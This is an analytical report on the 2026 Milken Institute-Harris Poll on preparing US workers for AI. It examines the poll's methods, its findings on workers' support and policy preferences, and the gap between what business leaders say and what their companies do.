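# The May 2026 Milken Institute-Harris Poll on Preparing US Workers for AI

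## How the poll was carried out

The Milken Institute-Harris Poll (2026), a US survey about AI and jobs, found that 83% of adults agree that preparing workers for AI should transcend partisan politics, with little difference between the parties. It also found that senior executives support measures to help workers far more often than their companies act on them. The pollsters call this difference the say-do gap.

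The Milken Institute, a nonprofit, nonpartisan think tank, made the poll with The Harris Poll. The Harris Poll is a polling and market research firm that has tracked US opinion since 1956 and now belongs to Stagwell, a listed marketing company. They released the results on 4 May 2026 at the Milken Institute Global Conference in Los Angeles, under the title *Bridging the Technology Advancement Gap: A New Consensus for the AI Era*.

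The survey is the seventh in the Listening Project, a yearly series that The Harris Poll's *The Listening Project* describes as a joint venture to help business, government and community leaders anticipate economic change. The subject varies, and in 2024 it was resilience and American competitiveness. AI came up that year mainly as a business risk. In the Milken Institute's (2024) slide deck, executives put AI and cybersecurity among the most disruptive issues in their industries, and job loss was one of several worries. The 2026 survey is entirely about AI and the workforce. Its press release calls the agreement "historic" and the gap between executives' words and actions "widening", but it gives no earlier measurement of either, so readers cannot check for a trend.

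Both sponsors have a stake in the subject. The Milken Institute is developing policy proposals on AI and work, and when the poll was released, it was about to publish research on free community college, one of the policies in the poll. Harris sells advice to companies. These interests are a reason to look closely at Harris's methods, though they don't make the results wrong.

### The samples

Harris polled 2,001 US adults. Of these, 1,280 (64%) were employed, and the poll reports their answers separately under "workers". The figures for Americans and for workers therefore come largely from the same people. The 502 "business leaders" are a separate sample of people at vice-president level or above in companies with at least $2 billion in revenue.

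Several of the 502 leaders may work for the same company, and a vice-president of marketing, for example, may know little about what the training department does. The share of leaders whose companies take part in a programme is therefore based on executives' reports about their employers, which are weaker evidence than a count of companies.

The poll's central phrase, "AI workforce readiness", means how well workers are prepared for the changes AI brings to their jobs. It refers to a goal rather than a particular policy.

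The release's methodology paragraph gives only the sample sizes and the definition of a business leader. It omits the field dates, recruitment and weighting methods, margin of error and question wording. The Next Big Think's *Live from Milken Global Conference 2026* (2026), a newsletter post by the Harris strategists Libby Rodney and Abbey Lunney, repeats the sample sizes and refers readers to a slide deck for the full research. The 2024 deck had a methodology slide, so the 2026 deck may include some of the missing details.

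For comparison, ABC News asks for a detailed statement of methodology, the full questionnaire and complete results before it will use a poll (Langer, 2025, *ABC News' polling methodology and standards*). Harris disclosed more about a consumer survey it ran for NerdWallet (2026) in the same week as the Milken release, giving exact field dates, the interview mode and a measure of precision.

The most important missing detail is the question wording. Many of the poll's results are levels of agreement, and some respondents tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Without the questionnaire, readers cannot judge how much the wording contributed to this.

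### Opt-in panels and their errors

The release does not state where the respondents came from. Harris usually polls online, and Macmillan's *The Harris Online Poll*, an older textbook page, says the firm's panel consists of volunteers. So the 2026 respondents very probably came from one or more opt-in panels, which are groups of people who signed up to take online surveys, often for small rewards. The main alternative is a probability panel, whose operator recruits members by picking home addresses or telephone numbers at random.

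Volunteers differ from the population, so pollsters weight their answers. If young men make up 10% of a sample and 13% of the country, each young man's answers count 1.3 times. Harris weights its monthly political poll by age within gender, region, race, marital status, household size, income, employment and education. It also weighted the February 2026 edition, *Monthly Harvard CAPS-Harris Poll* (2026), by party and ideology. Harris adjusts for how likely people are to be online as well, according to the Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll's *About us* page. It probably weighted the Milken survey in a similar way. But weighting can only correct for characteristics that the pollster measures. If people who join survey panels are more at ease with technology than others of the same age, income and education, the results of a poll about AI will still lean toward their views.

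Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a 2021 test of how much error remains after weighting. Pew gave the same questionnaire to three opt-in samples and three probability panels, each with about 5,000 people, and compared the weighted answers with 28 benchmarks from government data. The opt-in samples missed by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability panels by 2.6. Chance alone would produce an average error of well under one point in samples of that size, so nearly all of the 5.8 points came from who took part and how honestly they answered. The opt-in samples' average error was larger for adults under 30 (11.2 points) and Hispanic adults (10.8 points).

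Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, a chapter of the same study, found that opt-in samples understated the share of adults who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12 points on average. This was one of the largest errors, and it is relevant to the Milken survey's sample of workers. Weighting on employment can correct the share but cannot make the workers who join panels resemble those who do not.

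Random selection can also produce errors. Verasight, a survey vendor, points out that most polls using it rely on the assumption that people who ignore an invitation resemble those who accept, and that weighting cannot fix the result if they do not. Pew's data give this some support. All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the three opt-in samples came within a point of it. The 5.8 points are only a rough guide to the error in an opinion question, because Pew's benchmarks are facts about people's lives and no official record exists of what Americans think about AI policy. Even with an error of that size, the 83% who agreed would still be a very large majority.

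Some opt-in respondents don't try to answer the questions. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) examined 11,114 opt-in interviews from November 2024. Seven percent of respondents answered "Yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, a much larger share than honest answers would produce. Ten percent claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Removing everyone who failed trap questions like that one cut the share who answered "Yes" so often from 7% to 1%. Screening can therefore help a good deal, but the Milken release does not mention whether Harris screened anyone.

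The distortion in the general-population results is probably small. If 7% of a sample agree with everything and the poll shows 83% agreement, agreement among the rest is (83 − 7) ÷ 93, or about 82%. The same 7% would distort a rare answer more, raising a true 10% to 16%.

The business-leader sample is more vulnerable to false respondents, because senior executives are rare and paid surveys give people a reason to lie about their jobs. Suppose that one panel member in 1,000 is a senior executive at a company of that size and that one in 100 falsely claims to be. False claimants would then outnumber real executives ten to one until the pollster removed them. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, describes a survey of members of small churches that the Orthodox Studies Institute conducted through an opt-in panel. More than a quarter of the self-described Macedonian Orthodox were Black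 or Hispanic, and the institute did not believe the results. Langer also cites Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found signs of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of cases across several panels, and in 41% at one. Harris may well have used a specialist business panel that verifies employers and job titles, but the release does not specify whether it did.

### Sampling error and the party gap

Results from even a perfect random sample vary by chance. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage *p* among *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is largest when *p* is 50%. This formula is valid only if every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and that chance is unknown when people volunteer.

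Harris therefore reports a Bayesian credible interval. SurveyUSA's *Evolution from MOE to Credibility Interval* (2017) defines this as a range that has a 95% chance of containing the figure the pollster would get by interviewing every eligible person. The pollster calculates the range by combining the answers with a statistical model, which includes an assumption about how the respondents relate to everyone else. The 95% chance depends on the model being accurate, so if panel members differ from the public in ways the model leaves out, the true figure can lie well outside the range. The code of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which Langer quotes, allows such measures for opt-in polls only with a detailed description of the model behind them.

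Harris gave an interval of ±2.7 points for the NerdWallet survey of 2,072 adults. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2.2 points, so Harris's interval is a quarter wider, probably because weighting makes some answers count more than others. The table widens the margins for the Milken samples by the same proportion.

| Group | People | 95% margin under random sampling | Margin if a quarter wider |
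|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 2,001 | ±2.2 points | ±2.7 points |
| Workers | 1,280 | ±2.7 points | ±3.4 points |
| Business leaders | 502 | ±4.4 points | ±5.5 points |
| One party (assumed size) | 600 | ±4.0 points | ±5.0 points |

The release does not give the number of respondents in each party. The February Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll had 33% Democrats, 35% Republicans and 28% independents among registered voters, and the same shares would give between 560 and 700 of each in a sample of 2,001. With 600 people per party, the margin of error on the 3-point gap between Republicans (82%) and Democrats (85%) would be about 4.2 points, so the data would be consistent with anything from a one-point Republican lead to a seven-point Democratic lead. A 3-point gap would be statistically significant only with nearly 1,200 people in each party. The poll is good evidence that the parties do not differ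 widely on this question, but it does not show which party agrees more.

Comparisons between workers and business leaders need a difference of a little over 5 points, or between 6 and 7 with the wider margins.

### The six policies

Beyond the general statement about readiness, Harris tested support for six policies, which Rodney and Lunney list in their newsletter.

- Portable benefits, such as retirement savings or health cover, stay with workers when they change jobs.
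- Advance notice is a duty on employers to warn workers, and often the state, before layoffs or other workforce changes.
- AI workforce impact assessments are studies that a company must make of how a planned use of AI will affect its employees.
- Government-funded community college means public money for training and reskilling at local two-year colleges.
- Tax incentives are tax breaks, here presumably for employers that train or keep workers.
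- Wage insurance replaces part of the lost earnings of a displaced worker who takes a lower-paid job.

Each policy name could cover a wide range of laws. Advance notice could mean two weeks or six months, and wage insurance could replace a tenth of lost pay or half of it. Neither the release nor the newsletter includes the descriptions that respondents saw, so two people who support "advance notice" may have different rules in mind.

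### AI and US employment

Researchers disagree about whether AI is already reducing employment in the US. In March 2026, about 55% of US workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). In a probability-panel survey by the research group Epoch AI, one worker in five said that AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team once gave to a coworker or contractor, though people can lose tasks without losing their jobs. *Milken-Harris Poll* (Kornbluh and Rodney, 2026), a Fortune commentary by a Milken adviser and a Harris strategist, presents both sides of the dispute. A Stanford study found a 16% drop in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The Budget Lab at Yale, which tracks the whole labour market monthly, found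 that its measures of exposure were flat, within historical ranges or continuing on earlier trends, and unemployment was 4.3% in March 2026, roughly its level before the pandemic. Stanford's 2026 AI Index also reports falling employment among younger workers in exposed fields, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026), but this may rest on the same research. In the first quarter of 2026, 21% of employees told Gallup that their employer was cutting staff and 34% that it was hiring (James and Pendell, *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*), but neither figure separates AI from other causes. The Stanford and Yale findings can both be true. If young workers in exposed occupations made up 2% of all employment, a 16% fall among them would lower the national total by only about 0.3%, and a small rise in employment among other workers would offset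 it.

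## What workers and the wider public answered

Of the adults Harris polled, 83% agreed that AI workforce readiness should transcend partisan politics, including 82% of Republicans, 83% of independents and 85% of Democrats. Among business leaders, 90% agreed. About four in five adults also said the government needs to start preparing workforce transition programmes now, to help people whose jobs AI changes or eliminates.

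The results for the six policies are less complete. The Next Big Think reports that at least 57% of workers supported each policy, but it does not identify the policy at 57% or give figures for the other five. It refers readers to the slide deck, from slide 27 onward, for the details. The Milken Institute-Harris Poll press release lists three policies that majorities of workers and leaders support, which are impact assessments, advance notice and government-funded community college, but it gives no percentages. The 57% figure covers only workers. More than a third of the adults in the sample had no job, and retired people or students may think differently about policies such as a new tax break for employers.

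These accounts give party percentages only for the general statement about politics. *The 2026 Milken Institute–Harris Poll Listening Project* (2026), the Harris Poll web page that introduces the report, describes support for "protective measures and coordinated investment" as holding across party lines but gives no numbers. An overall figure of 57% is compatible with a real party difference. If workers were divided equally into Democrats, independents and Republicans, and 70%, 56% and 45% of them respectively supported a policy, the total would be 57% even though most Republicans did not support it. Harris's description suggests that the parties were closer than this, but it may refer to the policies as a group rather than to each one.

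### Support at work and fears about jobs

Most workers reported little help from their employers. The table combines results from The Next Big Think, MediaPost's *68% Of Workers Are Transitioning To AI 'On Their Own'* and the Fortune commentary by Kornbluh and Rodney. Gen Z means people born from about 1997, Gen X means those born between 1965 and 1980, and boomers are the generation before Gen X.

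| Answer | All workers | Separate figures by age |
|---|---|---|
| Are navigating the AI transition largely on their own | 68% | |
| Say leadership barely talks about AI | 61% | |
| Received no AI support from their employer in the past 12 months | 41% | Gen X and boomers 58% |
| Received AI tools to experiment with | 32% | |
| Received formal training | 22% | |
| Received transparent communication about how AI will affect their role | 16% | |
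| Feel they are training AI systems that could replace them | 46% | Gen Z 56% |
| Would be completely on their own if they lost their job to AI | 64% | |
| Expect to be better off in five years | 27% | |
| Believe AI can create more opportunities than it eliminates, with the right approach | 69% | |

The finding that 41% of workers received no support is one of the more concrete results, because it concerns what happened rather than how they felt. The Next Big Think calls the lack of support "abandonment dressed up in a strategy deck", which assumes that these workers needed it. According to the Census Bureau, nearly half of US workers were not using AI on the job in March 2026, and a roofer or a home carer may have had no AI to learn. The published summaries do not show how many of the 41% use AI at work. The group probably includes both workers whose employers neglected them and workers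 whose jobs barely involve AI.

Age made a large difference. If Gen X and boomers make up about two-fifths of the workers, their rate of 58% implies a rate of about 30% among younger workers. Older workers may have jobs that involve less AI, or employers may offer help to younger staff first.

The other 59% received some support, most often tools. Of all workers, 32% got tools to experiment with and 22% got formal training, so at least 10% got tools without training. That share is higher if some people had training without tools. Open communication was the least common form of support. In the Milken Institute's *Abundance and Disruption* (2026), the transcript of a conference panel that discussed the poll, the Brazilian entrepreneur Tallis Gomes argues that leaders are not talking about AI because they do not understand it. The poll doesn't show whether he is right, but his claim would explain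 why tools were more common than open communication, since a company can buy software without knowing which jobs it will change.

The 46% who feel they are training their replacements are reporting a suspicion, which for some workers has a clear basis. The Next Big Think gives the example of Meta, which, in the same week that it announced about 8,000 layoffs, began recording employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screenshots to train its AI models. Few employers are known to do anything so direct, and the poll did not establish how many of the 46% work for one that does. John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, said on the panel that Gen Z's answer was "completely counterintuitive", since people in their twenties are only starting their careers. The answer is less surprising if junior jobs are cut first, as many business leaders in the poll expect.

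Most laid-off employees in the US can claim unemployment insurance, so the 64% who expect to be on their own after losing a job to AI are not literally right. Many of them may not count a few months of partial pay as meaningful help. Kornbluh and Rodney argue that the country built such programmes for factory workers with one long-term employer and short spells out of work, and that gig and contract workers get little from them. Among the business leaders, 66% also thought that displaced workers would be on their own.

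Only 27% of workers expect to be better off in five years, compared with 68% of leaders. The Next Big Think's *The Consent Gap*, a later post by the same Harris strategists, gives a fuller version of the question, which is about being better off *financially* and *due to AI*. The other 73% would therefore include workers who expect a pay rise for some other reason or who think AI will make no difference, as well as any who expect AI to harm them.

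Most workers can think that AI could create more opportunity than it eliminates even if few expect to gain from it themselves, because the statement is about what AI *can* do *with the right approach*. A pessimist who expects governments and companies to choose the wrong approach could still agree with it. Ipsos (2026) got much more pessimistic answers in June when it had people choose between two outcomes. Of 1,533 respondents, 30% chose the view that AI would improve the worker experience by freeing up time from repetitive tasks, and 67% chose the view that it would make it worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure. Respondents were making a prediction, and the second option named two harms, which may have made it more attractive. Still, the difference is large enough to show that the 69% does not measure general optimism about AI at work.

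Kornbluh and Rodney write that the workers polled "do not want to stop the technology", but none of the published questions asked about stopping it. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports another poll, in which 70% of lower-wage workers would halt work on AI capable of replacing large numbers of people, though 48% saw potential in AI. These views are compatible, since a worker can welcome AI's help with their job without wanting to be replaced by it.

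### What workers said they would accept

Two-thirds of workers told Harris they would enrol in a government-sponsored AI retraining programme if they lost their job. Fewer would accept other changes. According to The Next Big Think, 39% would move to a new industry, 34% would take a pay cut if wage insurance "covered the gap", and 25% would settle for a job with lower status. Younger workers were more flexible, with 42% of Gen Z willing to take a pay cut. Among Gen X, 57% said they would need a guaranteed income during training to take part.

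At least 57% of workers support wage insurance, but only 34% would take a lower-paid job with it, so at least 23% support the policy but would not accept the kind of job it is meant for. These workers may want it for other people, or they may expect to find a job that pays as well as their old one. The question about taking a lower-paid job described insurance that "covered the gap", which would leave a worker's income unchanged. Actual wage insurance is usually less generous and replaces only part of the loss.

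Respondents can say they would retrain without committing to it, and a survey by Merit America (2025), a workforce-skills nonprofit, gives some idea of how many would follow through. Roughly a third of low-wage workers had taken part in a job training programme, and another third had considered one. Together, these two-thirds are close to the share in the Milken survey who say they would enrol. If interest turned into enrolment at the same rate, about half of those who say they would retrain would do so. The comparison is loose, because Merit America's respondents all had low wages and most had probably not just lost a job, which would have given them a strong reason to train. They named affordability as the biggest barrier, and this included more than the cost of the programme. Gen X workers in the Milken survey raised a similar concern, since they would need something to live on while they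 trained.

Kornbluh and Rodney conclude that workers want "help navigating the transition, not a check to sit it out". Merit America's results support the claim that people want to work, since more than three-quarters of its respondents said they would continue to find meaningful work even if a guaranteed income let them live comfortably without it. But the published Milken results do not include a question on direct payments, so they cannot show that workers would turn them down. Most Gen X workers also say they need income support before they can use help with the transition.

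### Differences between the published accounts

The people who ran the poll report slightly different figures for the share of respondents who said the government should start preparing transition programmes now. The Next Big Think gives 81%, while Kornbluh and Rodney and the later newsletter post give 80%. Rounding may explain the difference.

Accounts of the poll differ about the 68% who are navigating the transition alone. In Fortune, Kornbluh and Rodney give the figure directly after one for all Americans and do not mention workers, so readers would take it to describe the whole public. The other accounts attribute it to workers, which is almost certainly correct. The wording also varies, from "largely on their own" in the first newsletter and MediaPost to "entirely alone" in Fortune and The Next Big Think's later post. Because 59% of workers had received some support from their employer,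 if 68% felt entirely alone, at least 27% of all workers would have received support and still felt that way. "Largely" fits the other answers better and is probably closer to what Harris asked.

MediaPost also reports that 41% of workers received no "meaningful" support, whereas the word in the press release is "zero". A worker who received only useless training would fit MediaPost's description but not the press release's. If the questionnaire used the word "meaningful", the share of workers who received nothing at all is probably below 41%.

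On the conference panel, Gerzema said 61% of employees report that leaders have not talked to them about AI in the past 12 months. MediaPost uses a milder phrase, "barely talks about AI", and the quotation marks suggest that it comes from the survey. According to the Milken Institute transcript, Gerzema also described the business leaders as coming from companies with more than $200 billion in revenue. The correct figure is $2 billion, and the transcriber may have made the error.

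Kornbluh and Rodney leave out "with the right approach" when they report the 69%. They also list public-private partnerships as a proposal workers support, but the newsletter's six policies don't include them. Most of the discrepancies are too small to change the overall findings, but several make workers sound more isolated or more hopeful than the fuller wording does.

### Agreeing that an issue is above politics

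The statement that 83% accepted, that readiness should transcend partisan politics, is about how politicians should behave. It does not mention a law, a cost or anyone who would have to act. Someone who wants the government to stop companies from replacing staff with AI could agree with it, and so could someone who wants the government to leave companies to train people as they see fit. Each could also believe that the other party is playing politics with the issue. Disagreeing would mean saying that preparing workers *should* be a partisan matter, which few people of any party would want to say.

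Republicans and Democrats also often give similar answers to general statements about AI that propose no policy. In a Narrative Strategies survey of 1,033 registered voters, 73% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats agreed that AI will be the most significant technological change to happen to humanity. Among all voters surveyed, 71% agreed, 29% strongly and 42% somewhat. The Milken press release gives only a single total of 83%, so readers cannot tell how much of that agreement is strong.

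The call for government transition programmes is better evidence of a shared political view. It gives the task to the government and sets a time, and about 80% of adults accepted it even though people who distrust government programmes have an obvious reason to reject it. The press release does not give party percentages for this statement, which would test the claim of consensus better than those for the 83% result.

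### How much acquiescence can add

Survey researchers measure acquiescence with split-ballot experiments. They divide a sample at random, give each part a different version of the same question and compare the answers. Because the split is random, any difference larger than sampling error comes from the wording.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe a well-known experiment of this kind in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They asked one group whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness in the US, and about 60% did. They gave a second group the reverse statement, and about 57% agreed. So at most about 43% of the second group blamed individuals, some 17 points fewer than in the first. A third group had to choose between the two views, and 46% blamed individuals.

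Pew Research Center found a larger effect with a question about foreign policy. 55% agreed with the statement that the best way to ensure peace is through military strength, but 33% chose that view when Pew offered diplomacy as the alternative. Acquiescence is probably only part of the reason, since the second version also presented a rival view that people might not have thought of. Jon Krosnick and Presser reviewed eight comparisons between the two formats in *Question and Questionnaire Design* (2010). On average, the share of people who agreed with a statement was 14 percentage points higher than the share who chose the same view from a pair.

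Subtracting 14 points from the Milken results roughly illustrates how much the wording could matter. The 83% would fall to 69%, still a large majority, and the 80% to 66%. Support for the least popular policy would fall from 57% to 43%, no longer a majority. The actual effect may be smaller. Interviewers asked the questions in many of the older experiments, and some people agree with an interviewer out of politeness, whereas Harris's respondents probably answered on a screen. Harris may also have offered "support" and "oppose" as equal choices for the policies, which would reduce the problem. Even so, the wording matters much more for the policies near 57% than for the general statement.

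The parties more likely gave such similar answers because the statement contains little that supporters of either party would object to. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, would not explain the similarity. If a tenth of the people in every party agreed with everything, a true gap of 3.3 points between Democrats and Republicans would shrink only to about 3 points, and a large disagreement would still be visible.

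### The consensus of 2024

The Listening Project had also announced a new consensus in 2024, on other matters. Its report that year, *Building a Resilient America* (Milken Institute, 2024), was subtitled *The New Consensus for Action* and included a slide whose title begins "Everyone agrees". The 2026 report is subtitled *A New Consensus for the AI Era*. Harris polled 4,000 adults and 500 business leaders for the 2024 edition. Eighty-six percent of the adults agreed with a statement that begins "I want a more resilient America", and 76% agreed that business leaders should work more closely with government leaders on social challenges. Seventy-nine percent believed that securing the country's global leadership would improve their communities, and 78% believed it would improve their job security.

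Few people would oppose a more resilient country, so the 86% is no surprise. In 2024, Harris found between 76% and 86% agreement with several broad, agreeable goals, and the 83% in 2026 falls within that range. Respondents may have been sincere, but the result is about typical for statements of this kind in the series, so it gives little support to the press release's description of the consensus on AI as historic.

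In the 2024 survey, 81% of business leaders and 40% of adults thought the US economy was strong, a gap of 41 points. In 2026, the share who expect AI to make them better off is also 41 points higher among leaders than among workers. The questions are different and the exact match is a coincidence, but senior executives at large companies were already far more positive than the public about the economy in general. Some of the 2026 gap probably reflects their income and position rather than anything specific to AI.

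### Majorities for specific policies

In Harris's defense, the poll asked about more than general statements. Each of the six policies would require a government or an employer to act, and each still won a majority of workers. The answers also varied with the question. Agreement ranged from 83% for keeping readiness out of partisan politics to 57% for the least popular policy. On other questions, 46% felt they were training a replacement and 34% would take lower pay with insurance. A sample made up mostly of people who agree with everything could not have produced that spread. In 2024, too, respondents endorsed resilience in large numbers, but most did not call the economy strong. The majority support is probably real, at least for policies well above 57%, though respondents were judging short descriptions rather than detailed laws.

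However, majorities of this size are common for economic policies. *Americans Have Broad Agreement on Economic Policy* (Yokley, 2026) reports a March 2026 Morning Consult poll that asked 1,100 Americans about 25 policies. Most of the policies had more than 70% support, and several had about 85% or more. The least popular of the six AI policies would rank below most of those 25, although the other five may have done much better. An observer who knew how Americans usually answer questions about economic help would have expected majorities, although the title of the first newsletter from the Milken conference refers to "a Consensus Nobody Expected".

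One of Morning Consult's results favours Harris's view that such support can survive party conflict. The child tax credit had 80% support whether it was attributed to President Trump or to the Democrats. But that policy dates from the 1990s, and many families benefit from it. Few people have heard of an AI workforce impact assessment, so the public may change its mind more readily about that idea once one party adopts it and the other attacks it.

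## What business leaders said about themselves and their companies

The pollsters make three different comparisons with the business leaders' answers, but published accounts often treat them as one. For example, the Milken Institute-Harris Poll press release describes the pressure on leaders to exaggerate their progress with AI, then immediately refers to "this say-do gap", which it presents as the reason workers feel alone. But a company can exaggerate its use of AI or fail to train its staff without doing both.

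| Gap | One side | Other side | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and progress | 85% feel pressure to appear further along with AI than they are | 80% say they talk a good game but are still figuring AI out | Leaders |
| Priority and support | 87% call AI workforce readiness a top-three priority | 41% received no AI support from their employer in the past year | Leaders on one side, workers on the other |
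| Personal support and participation | 82% to 88% personally support each of six policies | 21% to 45% say their company participates | Leaders |

### Image and progress

Leaders can feel pressure to exaggerate without exaggerating, so the 85% figure doesn't measure how many companies mislead people. The 80% who said they talk a good game came closer to admitting that their own companies exaggerate. At least 65% of leaders agreed with both statements. But most large companies are still working out how to use such a new technology, and a leader could agree for that reason without having deceived investors or customers.

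Gerzema also reported that 81% of leaders believe most companies in their industry would be caught AI-washing if someone investigated. AI-washing means presenting a company's use of AI as more advanced than it is. The conference panel's moderator, Gadi Schwartz, gave the example of an "AI-powered" bug-spraying service that turns out to be an ordinary exterminator.

The 81% figure measures what leaders believe about other companies. Rodney and Lunney go further in The Next Big Think, writing that eight in ten leaders admit their companies' AI revolution is "mostly theater", but a leader who thinks rivals exaggerate has not admitted anything about their own firm. The question is still informative because people are often more candid about their industry than about themselves, and executives know how their industry's marketing compares with its products.

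Rodney and Lunney add that C-suite executives were more likely than vice-presidents to admit to this, and they conclude that honesty rises with rank, but they give no figures for either group. Top executives may feel more of the pressure because they speak to investors more often. If only 100 of the 502 leaders were in the C-suite, a difference of 8 points could easily be chance.

Other surveys also suggest that many companies have not got far with AI. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US financial executives in late 2025. They describe AI adoption as widespread but shallow. The median firm with 500 or more employees expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, or $258 per employee. Executives also perceived larger productivity gains than their companies' revenue and employment figures implied. Baslandze and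 colleagues think the revenue may come later.

Tallis Gomes, the Brazilian entrepreneur on the panel, explained the lack of progress by comparing AI with electricity. According to the Milken Institute transcript, he said US factories took 40 years to become more productive with electric power because they first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and left the rest of the factory unchanged. Gomes has an interest in this explanation because he sells AI software and training to companies that want to reorganise. But it does explain how a company could buy a lot of AI, announce it truthfully and gain little from it.

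### Priority and support

The second gap is between the 87% of leaders who call readiness a top-three business priority and the 41% of workers who received no AI support. The leaders all work for very large companies, whereas the workers may work for a restaurant, a school or themselves. For example, the overall figure would be 41% if a quarter of the workers had employers as large as the leaders' companies and 20% of those workers received no support, compared with 48% of the other workers. The two results are therefore compatible with large companies doing most of what their leaders claim.

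The 87% of leaders who called readiness a top-three priority is also hard to take literally, since sales, costs and new products compete for the same three places. If Harris had asked leaders to choose three items from a long list, 87% would be a remarkable result. If it asked them whether they agreed that readiness is a top-three priority, a tendency to agree, or politeness, could account for part of the result. The published accounts do not specify which method Harris used.

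Leaders and workers may also mean different things by readiness. To an executive, a ready workforce may be one that can use the AI tools the company has bought. Baslandze and colleagues found that an untrained workforce was among the top reasons companies gave for not investing in AI, so leaders have a commercial motive to care about this kind of readiness. A worker who fears being replaced may want to know whether their job will exist next year. An executive can sincerely prioritise AI skills while doing nothing about job security. Just Capital (2025), a nonprofit that studies corporate behaviour, similarly found that leaders emphasised AI training but most planned no extra support for departing employees.

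According to The Next Big Think, nearly a third of leaders said they spent much more on AI systems than on preparing staff for them. Since 87% of leaders called readiness a top priority, almost a fifth, at the least, must have said both. These leaders may not be neglecting their staff, because software and computing can cost more than a good training course. This result is weaker than a comparison of 87% with 41%, but it avoids the problem of different companies by using answers from the same leaders.

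### Personal support and company participation

Both figures in the third gap also come from the leaders. Between 82% and 88% personally support each of the six policies, but between 21% and 45% say their company participates. The Next Big Think gives only the two ranges, so readers cannot match the figures policy by policy. For any one policy, the difference must be between 37 points (82 minus 45) and 67 points (88 minus 21), which is far too large to be sampling error.

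What leaders meant by "participating" is much less clear. A company can take part in a wage insurance scheme only if one exists. It can work with a community college by helping to design a course, paying tuition fees or hiring the graduates, and leaders could reasonably disagree about which of these counts as participating. A company can also carry out an impact assessment voluntarily, but the assessment is mandatory only if a law requires it.

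Advance notice shows how much the results depend on interpretation. Federal law already requires most employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs, and nearly all of the leaders' companies must be large enough for it to apply. Yet at least 55% of leaders did not report taking part in advance notice, since no policy had more than 45% participation. They probably had in mind a separate promise to warn workers about changes caused by AI, which is how the press release describes the policy. Some may not have known what their company does.

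Leaders can also be consistent in supporting a law without acting on it alone. Someone who favours higher taxes to fund schools does not usually send the government extra money, because one person's contribution would make little difference and the point of the tax is that everyone pays. Several of the six policies are proposals for what governments should require or fund, so low participation in those may mostly reflect the absence of a law or programme.

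The press release refers to a "small minority" of companies implementing the policies, which is stronger than these figures support. The description may be fair for the policy at 21%, but 45% is nearly half. At least 45% of leaders must work for a company that participates in one or more of the six policies, and the true figure could be much higher because different companies may participate in different policies.

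The release also describes the gap as "widening", but earlier editions of the series provide no baseline for this. No slide title in the Milken Institute's 2024 deck mentions AI workforce readiness or company participation in these policies. The closest result is a 24-point gap labelled "Talent", on a slide about indicators on which businesses are falling behind, and it does not concern AI. The 2022 edition polled people attending the Milken conference, according to the Milken Institute and The Harris Poll's *New 2022 Milken Institute-Harris Poll Listening Project Survey Reveals Business Optimism* (2022), so its sample would not be comparable in any case. The gap may nonetheless be growing, because companies spend more on AI each year.

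### What leaders expect to happen

Among business leaders, 68% expect to be better off in five years, compared with 27% of workers. More than half of leaders (56%) expect companies to cut entry-level roles first, and a quarter expect about half of current workforce roles to be gone by 2031. These views are consistent if leaders expect AI to raise profits and executive pay while their companies employ fewer people.

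The last forecast is far more drastic than executives' forecasts for their own firms. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. US executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 1.2% over three years. Across the four countries, 63% of executives expected no effect and 8% expected a cut of more than 5%. Baslandze and colleagues found that large US firms expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7% in 2026, and half of the firms they surveyed, large and small, wrote that AI would replace no roles or responsibilities.

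The averages make the difference look larger than it is. Yotzov and colleagues offered executives five broad answers and counted every expected cut of more than 5% as a cut of 7.5%. An executive who expected to lose half the workforce would therefore have lowered the average no more than one who expected to lose 6%. If the 8% of executives who expected a cut above 5% all expected to lose half their workers, they alone would lower the true average by 4 points, compared with 0.6 points under the researchers' method. It is better to compare shares of executives. Only 8% expected any cut above 5%, while 25% of Harris's leaders expected about half of roles to go.

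Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the questions and who answered them. Harris asked about 2031, two or three years later than the other survey's horizon, and its leaders come only from very large companies, which tend to expect bigger cuts. The leaders may also have been thinking of the whole economy. A role can be "gone" without employment falling if its holder has moved to a redesigned job. Expectations were also changing quickly. UK executives expected AI to cut jobs by 0.8% over three years when asked in early 2025, and by 1.4% when asked again less than a year later.

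The researchers' method is stronger in how it recruits US executives. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta recruit them by telephone, verify their identities and do not pay them. Yotzov and colleagues chose this design partly because earlier research had found that impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of rare groups. They also found that executives' past forecasts of their own firms' sales and employment closely tracked the actual results. Harris has published no comparable check. Its 25% figure is better read as a sign that drastic expectations are common among executives than as an estimate of how many jobs will be lost.

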